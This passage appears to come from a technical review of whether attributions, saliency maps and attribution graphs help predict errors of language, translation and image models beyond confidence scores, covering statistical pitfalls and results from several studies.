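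Many studies instead test whether the AUROC has risen, usually with the DeLong test, which compares two AUROCs measured on the same cases. In *Testing for improvement in prediction model performance*, Pepe, Kerr and colleagues (2012) simulated what happens when researchers fit nested models and apply this test to the same data. The baseline marker had an AUROC of 0.7, and the new marker was either useless or moderately informative. The table shows how often each test found an improvement at the 5% level, including the Wald test, which divides the new marker's weight by its standard error.

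| Test | Useless marker, 100 subjects | Useless marker, 1,000 subjects | Informative marker, 100 subjects | Informative marker, 1,000 subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wald test of the weight | 4.8% | 5.1% | 38.8% | 90.8% |
| DeLong test of the AUROC | 0.0% | 0.2% | 3.9% | 28.0% |
| Bootstrap of the AUROC, refitting each time | 1.2% | 1.4% | 18.3% | 66.6% |

The DeLong test almost never gave a false positive, but it also missed most of the real improvements. Its standard error is meant for two scores that were fixed before anyone saw the data. In a nested comparison, the richer score is fitted by adding a new signal to the simpler one. If that signal is useless, its fitted weight is close to zero and both scores rank the cases almost identically. The test requires the difference in AUROC to be normally distributed, and Demler and colleagues showed that in this situation it is not.

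Vickers and colleagues concluded that researchers should test only the new marker's contribution to the regression, because also requiring a significant rise in the AUROC makes real improvements harder to detect. Chen and colleagues object that the problem is misuse of the DeLong test, which was designed for fixed models and independent test data. When they simulated fixed scores, the test gave false positives about 5% of the time, as it should.

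Both sides are partly right. The DeLong test is appropriate for the nested comparison described above, because that comparison fits the predictors on one part of the data and compares them on another. But the test compares only two particular trained predictors. If the fitting sample was too small, it may show no difference between them even when the explanation contains information about errors.

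Pepe and colleagues also prove that, for ideal predictors, all the common statements of "no improvement" are equivalent. If the true risk of an error depends at all on the explanation once confidence is known, then both the AUROC and the average gap in estimated risk between errors and correct predictions must rise. They therefore recommend a single test of whether the explanation matters, followed by an estimate of how much. For researchers who still want to test a performance measure, Pepe and colleagues suggest testing whether the gain exceeds a minimum worthwhile amount rather than zero.

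### How many errors a study needs

A formula by Hanley and McNeil gives an approximate standard error (SE) for an AUROC. The 2025 study *The utility of angiopoietin-2 and blood cell-derived biomarker indices*, on lung failure, used it to check whether 193 patients were enough. Let A be the AUROC, n₁ the number of errors and n₀ the number of correct predictions. Then

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁n₀)

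Q₁ = A/(2 − A) approximates the chance that two random errors both get higher risk scores than a random correct prediction. Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A) approximates the chance that one random error gets a higher risk score than two random correct predictions.

For 2,000 predictions with 400 errors and an AUROC of 0.75, Q₁ is 0.6 and Q₂ is 0.643. The numerator is 143.6 and the denominator is 640,000, which gives a standard error of 0.015 and a 95% interval from about 0.72 to 0.78. This interval is too wide to distinguish an AUROC of 0.75 from one of 0.76 in another study.

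A comparison on the same predictions is more precise. *Sample size and power analysis for ROC AUC differences in diagnostic tests* (2026) gives the variance of the difference as the sum of the two variances minus twice their covariance. If the two AUROC estimates were uncorrelated, the margin of error on their difference would be ±0.042. At a correlation of 0.9 it is ±0.013, and at 0.95 it is ±0.009. Nested predictors often agree closely, so high correlations are plausible, but with 2,000 predictions a gain of 0.01 would still be close to the margin of error. Narrowing the margin to ±0.005 at a correlation of 0.9 would take about 13,800 predictions, including 2,760 errors.

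The precision of an AUROC estimate depends more on the number of errors than on the number of predictions. If a stronger model made only 40 errors in 2,000 predictions, the margin on a single AUROC of 0.75 would grow from ±0.03 to ±0.09. Evaluating accurate models therefore requires much larger test sets.

All these figures are for independent predictions. *Artificial Intelligence for Breast MRI Lesion Classification* (2026) warns that the formula may understate the uncertainty when one patient contributes several lesions. The same problem can arise when a language model answers each question several times. Suppose the 2,000 predictions are eight answers to each of 250 questions, and all eight answers to a question have the same score and are either all right or all wrong. The study then has only 250 independent cases, and the standard error nearly triples, to 0.042. Althoubi collected eight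 answers per problem and therefore resampled whole problems.

### What creates a false increment

The increment is often inflated because the confidence-only predictor is too rigid. Suppose equal numbers of predictions have confidence scores of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90, and their accuracies are 60%, 90% and 90%. A logistic regression with a single term for confidence can't reproduce this pattern, because it has to give the third group a better chance of being right than the second. Adding an "explanation" that only indicates whether confidence exceeds 0.7 lowers the log loss by 0.014 bits, even though it contains no new information. With 2,000 predictions, the likelihood-ratio statistic would be about 39, ten times the threshold for significance.

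The problem is worse if the study uses the raw confidence score as its baseline and fits only the predictor that includes the explanation. For a model that reports 90% confidence on every answer and is right 80% of the time, recalibration alone reduces the log loss by 0.064 bits, and the study wrongly attributes that gain to the explanation. Studies can avoid this by fitting both predictors and allowing confidence to have a nonlinear effect, for example by giving each range of confidence its own term. If the model outputs a full set of probabilities, the baseline should include them too.

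Noise in the confidence score has a similar effect. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate this with simulated data in which hot weather increases both ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools. Sales and deaths correlated at 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced the correlation to −0.02, but controlling for people's rough ratings of how hot it felt reduced it only to 0.33, so ice cream sales still appeared to predict deaths. This spurious association was statistically significant in 92% of 10,000 repetitions.

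Collecting more data makes the problem worse, because a larger sample detects the leftover association more reliably. In one of their scenarios, with 300 observations and fairly good measurements (80% of the variance is real), the false-positive rate was 9%. In another, with 30,000 observations, equally good measurements and a weaker underlying association, it was 25%. The same distortion affects any attempt to show that one variable adds predictive value beyond another, because, as *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* (2025) points out, such studies rely on the same test as studies of confounding.

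Confidence scores based on a few repeated answers are noisy. Suppose a model gives its usual answer 60% of the time on hard questions and 90% of the time on easy ones, that this answer is correct at those same rates, and that hard and easy questions are equally common. If six of eight sampled answers agree, there is a 58% chance that the question is hard. Any feature of the explanation that tracks difficulty will then improve error prediction, although it would add nothing with a thousand sampled answers.

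This increment is a real improvement for a user who has only eight samples. But it does not show that the explanation contains information beyond the model's own uncertainty, because a few more samples might provide the same benefit. A fair study would compare the explanation with a second batch of answers that takes the same amount of computation.

Features taken from an explanation can also repeat information from the input. An attribution for a film review lists the words in the review. A classifier trained on such lists may learn that the model often misclassifies reviews containing "not", which improves error prediction without using the attribution scores. To check for this, researchers can train a third error predictor on confidence and plain features of the input, as Ye and Durrett did for word attributions.

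Pooling tasks with different error rates also inflates the increment. Suppose a model answers equal numbers of arithmetic and legal questions, all with 80% confidence, and gets 90% of the arithmetic and 60% of the law right. Its explanations contain digits for every arithmetic question and for no legal question. Across all questions, whether an explanation contains digits predicts errors with an AUROC of 0.70. Within either subject the AUROC is 0.5, because the digits only identify the subject. Including the task as an input to both predictors removes this inflation.

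In Chapagai and colleagues' radiograph study, the saliency measure's AUROC in Hanoi was 0.618 across all types of finding pooled together, but the median within single types was 0.53. Much of the pooled result reflected which types of finding the network flagged and how often each type was wrong.

Labeling errors can also inflate the increment. Suppose 80% of answers are right whatever their length, but the grader wrongly rejects one in ten of the correct long answers. The recorded accuracy is then 72% for long answers and 80% for short ones, so length appears to predict the model's errors when it is only predicting the grader's. Althoubi cites a proof by Santilli and colleagues that such graders distort comparisons of confidence scores, and instead graded by exact match of numbers or option letters. Length can still influence these grades, though much less, because responses counted as wrong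 if the grader could not extract an option, and those responses tended to be longer, especially for Google's Gemma models.

Even with a perfect grader, length may predict errors because harder problems often need longer answers. Any other feature of a reasoning trace therefore has to add information beyond both length and confidence. Counts of hedging words, for instance, no longer help predict errors once an analysis controls for length.

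Testing a predictor on the data used to fit it guarantees an apparent gain from added features. On average, q useless features reduce the log loss on N fitted predictions by about q/(2N × 0.693) bits. For 50 features and 2,000 predictions, that is 0.018 bits. Separate test data remove this gain, but a claim that a predictor works on new benchmarks must be tested on benchmarks not used for fitting. Althoubi combined six signals in a predictor fitted on one mathematics benchmark. Over five benchmarks, including that one, the combination's mean AUROC was 0.0118 higher than that of agreement among answers alone. On the four benchmarks not used for fitting, it was 0.0003 lower.

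In cross-validation, researchers divide the data into, say, ten parts and test on each in turn after fitting on the other nine. The ten results aren't independent, because the fitting sets overlap heavily. *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 210 studies in prominent journals that had tested for differences between cross-validated models, and found that 97% had ignored this dependence. In simulations of equally good models, the usual tests at the 5% level found a difference about 19% of the time. Repeating the cross-validation 30 times raised this to 77%. The DeLong test, which gives too few false positives on fitting data, gave too many here, with rates of 21% and 77% on one dataset. Zeng and colleagues propose a test based on repeated splits into halves. With enough data, researchers can avoid the problem by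 using a single held-out test set.

Finally, a team that tries many signals will find some that seem to work. With 20 independent useless signals, the chance that at least one passes a 5% test is 64%. An explanation offers far more than 20 possible features, and readers seldom learn how many the researchers tried. The Holm correction deals with this by requiring the smallest p-value to be below 0.05 divided by the number of tests, with a slightly looser threshold for each p-value after that.

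Althoubi tested 280 attempts to improve majority voting by giving more weight to confident answers, and corrected the significance threshold for the number of tests. Chance alone would produce about 14 p-values below 0.05. Only five were that low, and the smallest, 0.016, was far above the corrected threshold of 0.00018. Where feasible, a simpler safeguard is to declare the features and the analysis in advance, as Chapagai and colleagues did for their main test.

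Researchers can check for several of these problems at once by shuffling the explanations among predictions with similar confidence from the same task, then repeating the whole analysis, including any feature selection. Shuffling breaks the link between explanations and errors, so any remaining increment comes from the procedure. This check will not detect a biased grader or features that copy the input, because shuffling destroys those associations too.

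### When only the log loss improves

Pepe and colleagues proved that any real information about errors raises the AUROC of an ideal predictor. But predictors fitted on finite data often improve in log loss and not in AUROC, for several possible reasons.

An explanation may correct the overall level of the error estimates without changing their order. Suppose an error predictor expects 20% of answers to be wrong, but at a new hospital 40% are. If the predictor detects the change from unusual saliency maps and raises every estimate to 40%, log loss falls by 0.15 bits, but the AUROC within that hospital stays the same because all the estimates moved together. The correction is useful for deciding whether to use the model there at all, but it doesn't help a doctor choose which cases to check.

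Sampling error can also hide a small but real rise in AUROC. With 2,000 predictions, a likelihood-ratio test can detect an improvement in log loss of about 0.0014 bits per prediction, while the margin of error on a difference in AUROC may be around 0.01. A detectable improvement in log loss is therefore consistent with no detectable rise in AUROC, because the sample may be too small to show one.

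As the earlier referral example showed, new information changes a decision only if it moves an estimate across the threshold for acting. Pepe and colleagues studied 284 patients who might have a narrowed kidney artery. Adding a blood test to the existing risk score raised the AUROC from 0.78 to 0.82, and the addition was highly significant (p < 0.001). They also considered a policy of investigating everyone with a risk above 25% and calculated its net benefit, which credits correct referrals and subtracts a penalty for needless ones. The net benefit rose from 6.4% to 8.6%, but the interval for the gain ran from −0.6 to 5.1 percentage points. The data were therefore compatible with no improvement in that decision, even though the blood test clearly contained new information.

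Althoubi's voting experiment is a more extreme case. Several of the signals were good at ranking right answers above wrong ones, but weighting the votes by them left the outcome unchanged in 98.5% of comparisons. When the outcome did change, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time.

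## Do word attributions reveal the errors of language classifiers?

In *Can Explanations Be Useful for Calibrating Black Box Models?*, Ye and Durrett (2021) tested whether word attributions could pick out a model's wrong answers, using a nested comparison that avoids several of the false increments described above. Their model was RoBERTa, a small language model by today's standards, which answered questions by picking out a phrase from a passage. It had learned to do this on SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia articles. Its F1 score, which gives partial credit when an answer shares some words with the reference answer, was 92 on SQuAD but fell to between 62 and 68 on three less familiar sets of questions.

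### Scoring words by masking them

LIME and SHAP, the two attribution methods in the study, need no access to a model's internal workings. For text, they make altered copies of the input by hiding random subsets of its words behind a mask symbol. They then fit a linear formula to the probability that the model gives its original answer on each copy:

g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + φ₂z₂ + … + φₙzₙ

Here zᵢ is 1 when word i is visible and 0 when a mask covers it, and φᵢ is the word's attribution.

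Suppose a model answers "Who founded Microsoft in 1975?" with a probability of 0.9. Masking only "1975" lowers the probability to 0.8, masking only "Microsoft" lowers it to 0.3, and masking both lowers it to 0.2. The formula fits all four results exactly if "Microsoft" gets 0.6, "1975" gets 0.1 and φ₀ is 0.2. These three numbers add up to the original confidence score of 0.9, so, as with some saliency maps, they can add information to that score only through how they divide it.

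A real question and its passage contain too many words to mask every combination of them, so Ye and Durrett used 2,048 altered copies per question. LIME gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, gives the most weight to copies with nearly all or nearly none of the words masked. This weighting makes the attributions approximate Shapley values, which are used in game theory to divide a joint payoff among players.

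### The error predictor and its control

An error predictor needs the same list of inputs for every question, but each question has different words. Ye and Durrett therefore added up the attributions by kind of word. They tagged every word with its segment (question, passage or answer) and one of 25 parts of speech, then computed a sum for each segment and for each pairing of a segment with a part of speech. This gave 78 sums, such as the total attribution of proper nouns in the question. They then trained a random forest, which averages several hundred decision trees, on 500 labelled predictions to learn which sums accompany correct answers.

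Because these sums also reflect which words a question contains, the study includes a control called BOWPROP. It uses the probabilities of the model's five likeliest answers, the lengths of the passage and the answer, and 78 features that describe the same kinds of words without their attributions. The full predictor uses these 85 features plus the 78 attribution sums. Any real difference between the two must come from the attributions or from the masked runs used to compute them.

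Ye and Durrett compared predictors by the area under a coverage-F1 curve. This is a risk-coverage curve that plots the average F1 of the answers kept instead of their error rate, so a larger area is better. They also tested two inference tasks with a similar design, QNLI (deciding whether a sentence contains the answer to a question) and MRPC (deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing). Results for these two tasks are standard classification AUCs. All results are averages over 20 random splits, in points out of 100, and some gains differ slightly from the gap between columns because of rounding.

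| Dataset | Raw confidence | Forest without word features | BOWPROP | BOWPROP plus LIME | Gain from LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial SQuAD | 70.9 | 76.8 | 77.4 | 83.9 | 6.4 |
| TriviaQA | 76.7 | 76.6 | 77.6 | 78.7 | 1.1 |
| HotpotQA | 75.7 | 76.8 | 76.6 | 78.2 | 1.6 |
| QNLI | 41.2 | 59.5 | 82.0 | 82.6 | 0.7 |
| MRPC | 50.0 | 77.9 | 79.3 | 81.0 | 1.7 |

Without the control, the attributions would have looked far more useful than they were. On QNLI, the full predictor beat raw confidence by 41 points, but BOWPROP achieved nearly all of that gain without any attributions. The model had trained on a different inference task and was right only about half the time on QNLI. On a yes/no task, predicting whether the model is wrong amounts to solving the task. Nouns that appear in both the question and the sentence are a good clue to whether the sentence answers the question, and the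 predictor could learn to use that clue without learning much about the model.

SHAP's gains were smaller than LIME's on every dataset. They were 5.5, 0.6 and 1.2 points on the three question sets, and 0.0 and 1.4 points on the inference tasks. LIME's average gain exceeded its standard deviation across the 20 splits on every dataset. But those splits reuse the same questions, so they don't show how much the gains would vary with new ones.

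### Why one gain was so large

The largest gain came on artificial questions. Jia and Liang made adversarial SQuAD by adding to each passage a distractor, a sentence that resembles the question but contains a wrong answer. Suppose the question asks where Marie Curie studied physics, and the distractor is "Anna Weber studied physics in the city of Leeds." A model that gives little weight to the name will answer "Leeds", and may do so confidently because the rest of the sentence closely matches the question.

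Confidence was a poor guide on these questions. The average F1 was 72.4 for the most confident quarter of answers and 70.4 for the most confident three quarters. Counting kinds of words adds little, since every passage had a distractor. But the attribution of proper nouns in the question was the predictor's most important feature, and it measures almost directly whether the model used the name. Adding the attributions to BOWPROP raised the average F1 of the top quarter from 82.9 to 92.3.

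This shows that attributions can reveal errors that confidence misses if many of the errors share a cause that an attribution happens to measure. Errors on TriviaQA and HotpotQA presumably have more varied causes, and confidence already ranked those answers better. For ordinary questions, the gain is probably closer to 1 to 2 points than to 6.4.

The extra model runs are another possible explanation. The full predictor had the results of 2,048 additional runs per question, while BOWPROP had none. A few well-chosen runs might have worked just as well. One could mask the names in the question and check whether the model still answers "Leeds", or delete one sentence of the passage at a time. Attributions summarize such runs, so in one sense the information is the same, but if a dozen runs were enough, there would be no need to compute a score for every word.

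LIME and SHAP weight the masked copies very differently, yet their gains on the adversarial questions were within a point of each other. This is only weak evidence that running the model on the masked copies matters more than the weighting formula. Ye and Durrett did not include a control with the same number of runs and no attributions, which would settle the question.

### Transfer to other questions

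The relationship between attributions and errors often changed from one dataset to another. A LIME predictor trained on adversarial SQuAD scored 71.4 on HotpotQA, where raw confidence scored 75.7. One trained on HotpotQA scored 68.8 on adversarial SQuAD, where raw confidence scored 70.9. LIME predictors transferred better between TriviaQA and HotpotQA, beating raw confidence by a little over a point in both directions. They also beat BOWPROP by 2.0 points on HotpotQA and 1.0 on TriviaQA.

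The attributions were more robust when the training data included ordinary SQuAD questions. Ye and Durrett trained predictors on an even mix of SQuAD and TriviaQA, then tested them on an even mix of SQuAD and adversarial SQuAD. Although the training data contained no distractors, the area was 90.9 with attributions and 85.3 without them.

For anyone with access to the question-answering model's weights, fine-tuning the model may be a better use of 500 labelled examples. Fine-tuning raised the area to 92.7 on adversarial SQuAD and 82.5 on HotpotQA, partly because the model then answered more questions correctly. On TriviaQA, it reached only 77.6, slightly less than the LIME predictor.

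### Attributions as a training penalty

Li, Hu and Chen (2022), in *Calibration Meets Explanation*, used attributions to change the confidence score. During training, their method compares examples the classifier gets wrong with examples it gets right. It multiplies the size of each example's attributions by the classifier's confidence, and adds a penalty if the product is larger for the misclassified example. This is meant to lower confidence when no word strongly supports the answer.

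Expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. For BERT, another small language model, it fell from 2.54% to 1.11% on an inference task like the one in its training data. Part of this gain remained after temperature scaling, a standard recalibration method that divides the model's raw scores by a constant. With scaling, the error was 1.14% for ordinary BERT and 0.64% for the new version. On HellaSWAG, an unfamiliar test of common sense, the errors with scaling were 12.83% and 2.11%, respectively.

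These results do not test whether attributions improve error prediction beyond confidence alone. They compare the calibration of two confidence scores, not how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones, and the attributions play no part after training. The penalty also depends on confidence, so a version without attributions might achieve some of the same improvement.

### Invented answers

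In *On Early Detection of Hallucinations in Factual Question Answering*, Snyder, Moisescu and Zafar (2023) tested whether attributions can reveal when models that write their own answers invent facts. They hypothesized that attributions concentrate on a few key words when the answer is right and spread over the whole question when the model invents one. They used integrated gradients, a method that moves the input in 50 steps from a blank to the actual words and averages the output's sensitivity to each word along the way. Six open models answered trivia questions and questions about capitals, company founders and birthplaces. For each model and question set, they trained separate error predictors on the attributions, the output probabilities and the model's internal states.

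The confidence baseline, a predictor based on probabilities, had a higher AUROC than the predictor based on attributions in all 24 combinations of model and question set (0.59 to 0.72 against 0.34 to 0.68). Predictors based on activations in the final layer reached 0.64 to 0.80. The hypothesis about spread did not hold up well either, since attributions for questions about capitals, founders and birthplaces were on average more concentrated when the answer was invented. *DioR* (2025) nevertheless adopted the idea as a signal that a model needs to look something up.

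Still, these figures are weak evidence that the attributions contained nothing useful. With about 2,000 test questions on capitals, the margin of error is only about ±0.03, so a score of 0.34 on a random split suggests that something went wrong in training the predictor. A predictor trained on all four kinds of signal at once did no better than those trained on single signals, but Snyder and colleagues suggest that its mixed architecture may have been hard to train. The experiment therefore leaves open what attributions add to confidence.

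### Translations unrelated to their source

Attributions have been more successful at revealing errors in machine translation, where a hallucination is a translation unrelated to the source sentence. A translation model predicts each word from the source and the words it has already produced. If the source has little influence, the model may continue its own text fluently and give each word a high probability. Attributions can directly measure the source's share of the influence.

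Dale, Voita and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation*, computed this share for 3,415 German-to-English translations. The translations and their expert labels came from Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022), in *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*. The confidence score was the average log-probability of the words. For detecting translations with no connection to the source, the source's share had an AUROC of 0.987, against 0.935 for confidence. At a threshold that caught 90% of these cases, 67% of the translations flagged by the source's share were real cases, against 31% for confidence. For hallucinations of all kinds, the AUROCs were much closer, at 0.849 for the source's share and 0.830 for confidence.

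*Optimal Transport for Unsupervised Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation* (Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues, 2022) scored the same translations using attention weights, which govern how much the model draws on each source word. The score measures how far these weights depart from an even spread and from the patterns of good translations. It detected hallucinations with an AUROC of 0.872, compared with 0.834 for confidence. Its advantage was greatest for translations that keep repeating a phrase (0.857 against 0.711). Confidence was slightly better for translations that departed largely, but not completely, from the source.

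Both studies compared attributions with confidence but did not combine the two, so neither measured how much attributions add to confidence. The gap for completely unrelated translations is wide enough that attributions probably do add something. But the labels only separate hallucinations from all other translations, including 1,044 with less severe errors. Dale and colleagues found that source share was distributed much the same for these 1,044 as for correct translations, so it does little to identify ordinary mistakes, though it can reveal rare and serious failures.

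The results also vary with the data. In *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) trained a small classifier on attribution patterns and obtained AUROCs of 0.914 for German to English and 0.965 for English to Chinese. The model's own probability score reached only 0.377 and 0.498. The German-to-English test used European legal texts, which were unlike the model's training data, and this may be why confidence did so much worse than in Dale's study.

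The two teams even disagree about which attribution pattern marks a hallucination. When Xu and colleagues provoked hallucinations by adding misspellings and stray words, the source's share of the influence was slightly higher than normal. These hallucinations stood out because the source's influence came from a few words and stayed on them as the translation progressed. *HalOmi* (Dale, Voita and colleagues, 2023) later tested detectors on 18 translation directions and found that conclusions from a single language pair mostly did not hold.

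Combining hallucination detectors seems to help. *Enhanced Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation through Simple Detector Aggregation* (2024) reports consistent improvements on two annotated datasets. This suggests that the detectors capture partly different information, but a gain from combining them doesn't show how much information an attribution adds to a confidence score.

### Attribution graphs

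More recent work traces the influence of a model's internal parts as well as its input words. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) used this approach to find wrong steps in the reasoning of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. They replaced part of each layer with a transcoder, a network that imitates the original computation using a small number of active features. Some features correspond to recognisable concepts, such as multiplication. They then worked backwards from the model's output at the end of a step to build an attribution graph, in which the nodes are words and features and the links show how strongly one influences another. A classifier used summaries of the graph, such as the number of active features and the density of the links, to predict whether the step was wrong.

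| Task | Best confidence score | Graph classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.765 | 0.925 |
| Boolean logic | 0.588 | 0.759 |
| School mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 0.626 | 0.702 |

The graph classifier had much higher AUROCs than the confidence scores, but this was not a nested comparison. The confidence scores were single numbers with no training on errors, whereas the graph classifier learned from labelled steps. Its inputs also included the top token's probability and the output's entropy, which are themselves measures of confidence. Removing these two and the node counts lowered the arithmetic AUROC only from 0.925 to 0.896, so most of the performance did not depend on them. The comparison did not include the same classifier trained on confidence scores alone.

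Zhao and colleagues may also have measured confidence at the wrong token. They used the last token of each step, which may be a full stop or a line break. In a step such as "15 + 7 = 23", the uncertainty is likely to show up where the model produces the result. A better baseline would use the lowest token probability in the step. This seems unlikely to close the 16-point gap in arithmetic, but it might close much of the smaller gap on the school problems.

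Even the arithmetic result would be hard to use, because only 1.2% of the steps were wrong. Among 10,000 steps, about 120 would be errors. A threshold that caught 95% of them would also flag 37% of the correct steps, so a reviewer would find roughly one error in every 33 flagged steps. The best baseline would flag 63% of the correct steps to catch the same share of errors.

Like Ye and Durrett's predictors, the classifiers transferred poorly. A classifier trained on arithmetic scored 0.570 on the school problems, below the best confidence score, and one trained on Boolean logic scored 0.444, worse than chance. Training on all three tasks together restored most of the performance.

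Zhao and colleagues say their method takes too much computation for routine checking, and they value it mainly for studying why models fail. In one case, the model multiplied before finishing an addition inside brackets. The graph showed an unusually active multiplication feature, and when the team switched that feature off, the model reached the correct answer. A confidence score could have flagged the step but would not have shown which feature to switch off.

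Two studies extend the approach. *CodeCircuit* (2026) builds a graph for each line of generated code, and its features again include the top token's probability and the output entropy. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) studies systems that consult documents before answering and finds that correct answers tend to have deeper and better-connected graphs. Its classifier uses only the structure of the graph. Measuring what the graphs add to confidence would require comparing a classifier that uses confidence alone with one that uses both.

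Nobody appears to have repeated Ye and Durrett's comparison on a current language model. Their method would need thousands of extra runs per answer, but a much smaller test could compare a few dozen masked runs with a control that uses the same amount of computation.

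## Do attributions reveal the errors of image and tabular classifiers?

Early experiments with images seemed to show that saliency maps help to predict errors. In *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018) studied a network that answers questions about photographs, such as "What color is the umbrella?", by choosing among 1,000 possible answers. They mainly tested whether explanations help people foresee the network's mistakes, and found no significant benefit. For comparison, they also trained automatic error predictors on various signals, including maps from Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of an image that raised the score of the chosen answer.

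| What the error predictor received | Predictions it judged correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing (it always expects a right answer) | 58.3% |
| Probability of the top answer | 60% |
| Five highest probabilities | 61.4% |
| Question words and general image features | 65% |
| Question words and a Grad-CAM map | 73.1% |
| All 1,000 probabilities | 81% |

The maps predicted errors better than the probability of the top answer, but all 1,000 probabilities together did better still, without any explanation. They show which answers the network rated as likely, and so roughly what kind of question it was given, which helps predict errors because the network was poor at some kinds, such as counting. No error predictor received both the maps and the probabilities, so the experiment doesn't show whether the maps add anything to the network's ordinary output. The maps' eight-point advantage over general image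 features doesn't measure what they would add to those features either, because the maps replaced them instead of being used alongside them.

Jha, Raj and colleagues (2019), in *Attribution-Based Confidence Metric For Deep Neural Networks*, built a new confidence score from attributions. Their method divides each pixel's attribution Aⱼ by the pixel's value xⱼ, which approximates how sensitive the output is to that pixel. It then makes many altered copies of the image, blanking pixel j with probability

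Pⱼ = |Aⱼ/xⱼ| / Σₖ |Aₖ/xₖ|

One method blanks high-attribution pixels in copies of an image and scores the prediction by the fraction of copies that keep the original label. One example image shows a sailing boat with a sticker designed to make networks report a banana. The wrong label depends on a small region, so blanking those pixels often restores the right one. Without the sticker, the same kind of blanking leaves the label unchanged.

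For a network trained on handwritten digits, 70% of ordinary digits scored above 0.85, compared with 19% of clothing pictures and 26% of letter pictures. A digit classifier is always wrong about clothing, so the score responds to one kind of error. But Jha and colleagues reported no AUROC for ordinary misread digits, and their only comparison with calibrated confidence was a plot for digits rotated by 50 degrees. They compared three attribution methods with each other but not with blanking pixels at random. As with LIME, the useful information may come from rerunning the model, and the attributions may only reduce the number of runs needed.

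Wu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, used formal explanations, which are sets of pixels that guarantee the label. For digits, if the pixels in the set stay the same, changing the others by up to 5% cannot alter the network's answer, and the guarantee needs every pixel in the set. In one small digit classifier, these sets averaged 177 of the 784 pixels when the answer was right and 399 when it was wrong. A large set means the label is fragile, since it holds only if much of the image stays fixed.

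The size of the explanation alone was competitive with the top probability at detecting errors for both digits and traffic signs. Wu and colleagues then trained a classifier to detect errors from both signals together, and it was right on 82% of the digits and 73% of the signs in test samples of 300. They did not train the same classifier on the probability alone, so their results don't show that the combination beat confidence. The two signals probably overlap a good deal, because a small change to an image can most easily switch the network to another label when the two labels already have similar probabilities.

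The classifiers had misread about half of the digits and signs in these samples, which makes the detectors look more useful than they would be in practice. One of the digit classifiers misread about 62 of every 1,000 digits. A detector that correctly identified 82% of errors and 82% of correct answers would catch 51 of those 62 errors but also flag 169 correct answers. With the faster search method, each explanation took 28 to 251 seconds on average, depending on the network.

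Tersol Montserrat, Loftus and Daihes (2023), in *A Saliency-based Clustering Framework for Identifying Aberrant Predictions*, applied saliency maps to a working product, a classifier that detects broken limbs in radiographs of animals. They cropped each radiograph to the region its map highlighted, trained a second network to describe the crops, and sorted the crops into six clusters. In one cluster, 81% of the predictions rested on regions that gave no good reason to suspect a fracture. The original classifier's precision (the share of its fracture reports that were right) was 76.8%. In the other five clusters, precision was between 91.5% and 100%, while recall (the share of fractures found) fell by 7.2%.

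The comparison was with the unmodified original classifier. Raising that classifier's confidence threshold would normally also increase precision and reduce recall, so the gain may not require saliency maps. The second network also received the cropped radiograph, so some of the improvement may come from processing the image a second time.

### A test across three hospitals

None of these results comes from a nested comparison. Chapagai and colleagues ran a large one in the setting where a warning would be most useful, when a hospital installs a model trained elsewhere. They trained a convolutional network (DenseNet-121) and a vision transformer (ViT-B/16) on radiographs from the NIH Clinical Center in the United States. They then tested both on new patients from the same hospital and on radiographs from other hospitals.

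| Site | Radiographs | Decisions per network | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH Clinical Center, USA | 21,834 | 262,008 | Text of radiology reports |
| Stanford Hospital, USA | 720 | 5,760 | Consensus of three or five radiologists |
| Two hospitals in Hanoi, Vietnam | 3,000 | 36,000 | Consensus of five radiologists |

Each network made 303,768 decisions, and the main errors were false alarms. Depending on the network and site, between 47% and 66% of the flagged findings were absent according to the labels.

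The team's measure of how strongly a map concentrates on the chest, called anatomical enrichment, is

E = (Σ L(u) over the chest / Σ L(u) over the whole image) / (area of the chest / area of the image)

L(u) is the attribution at pixel u. If the chest covers half of the image and contains 80% of the attribution, E is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. A map spread evenly over the image has an E of 1. Dividing by the chest's share of the image corrects for the different margins that hospitals leave around the chest. If the same 80% fell in a chest that covered 64% of the image, E would be 1.25.

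The team specified three hypotheses before the analysis. First, maps for the same finding would be less concentrated on the chest at a new hospital. Second, wrong flags would have less concentrated maps than right ones. Third, adding enrichment to confidence would improve error prediction at new hospitals.

The first hypothesis held for the convolutional network when each type of finding was analysed separately. After a correction for multiple tests, maps were less concentrated for five of six types at Stanford and four of ten in Hanoi, and more concentrated for none. Pooling all findings showed no clear change because the mix of findings differed between hospitals. The transformer's maps became more concentrated for some findings and less concentrated for others. Maps can therefore reveal a change in the images, but this doesn't show which predictions to distrust, or even whether the model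 has become less reliable.

The table below gives the results for the other two hypotheses. The first two columns show the AUROC for predicting errors among flagged findings, first from the decision margin alone and then from the enrichment of Grad-CAM maps alone. The last column shows the change in AUROC from adding enrichment to the confidence-based error predictor fitted at the NIH hospital.

| Network and site | Margin | Enrichment | Change from adding enrichment (95% interval) |
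|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, NIH | 0.646 | 0.484 | +0.0022 (−0.0011 to 0.0052) |
| Convolutional, Stanford | 0.607 | 0.487 | −0.0087 (−0.0205 to 0.0044) |
| Convolutional, Hanoi | 0.685 | 0.618 | −0.0233 (−0.0315 to −0.0155) |
| Transformer, NIH | 0.660 | 0.524 | +0.0002 (−0.0023 to 0.0024) |
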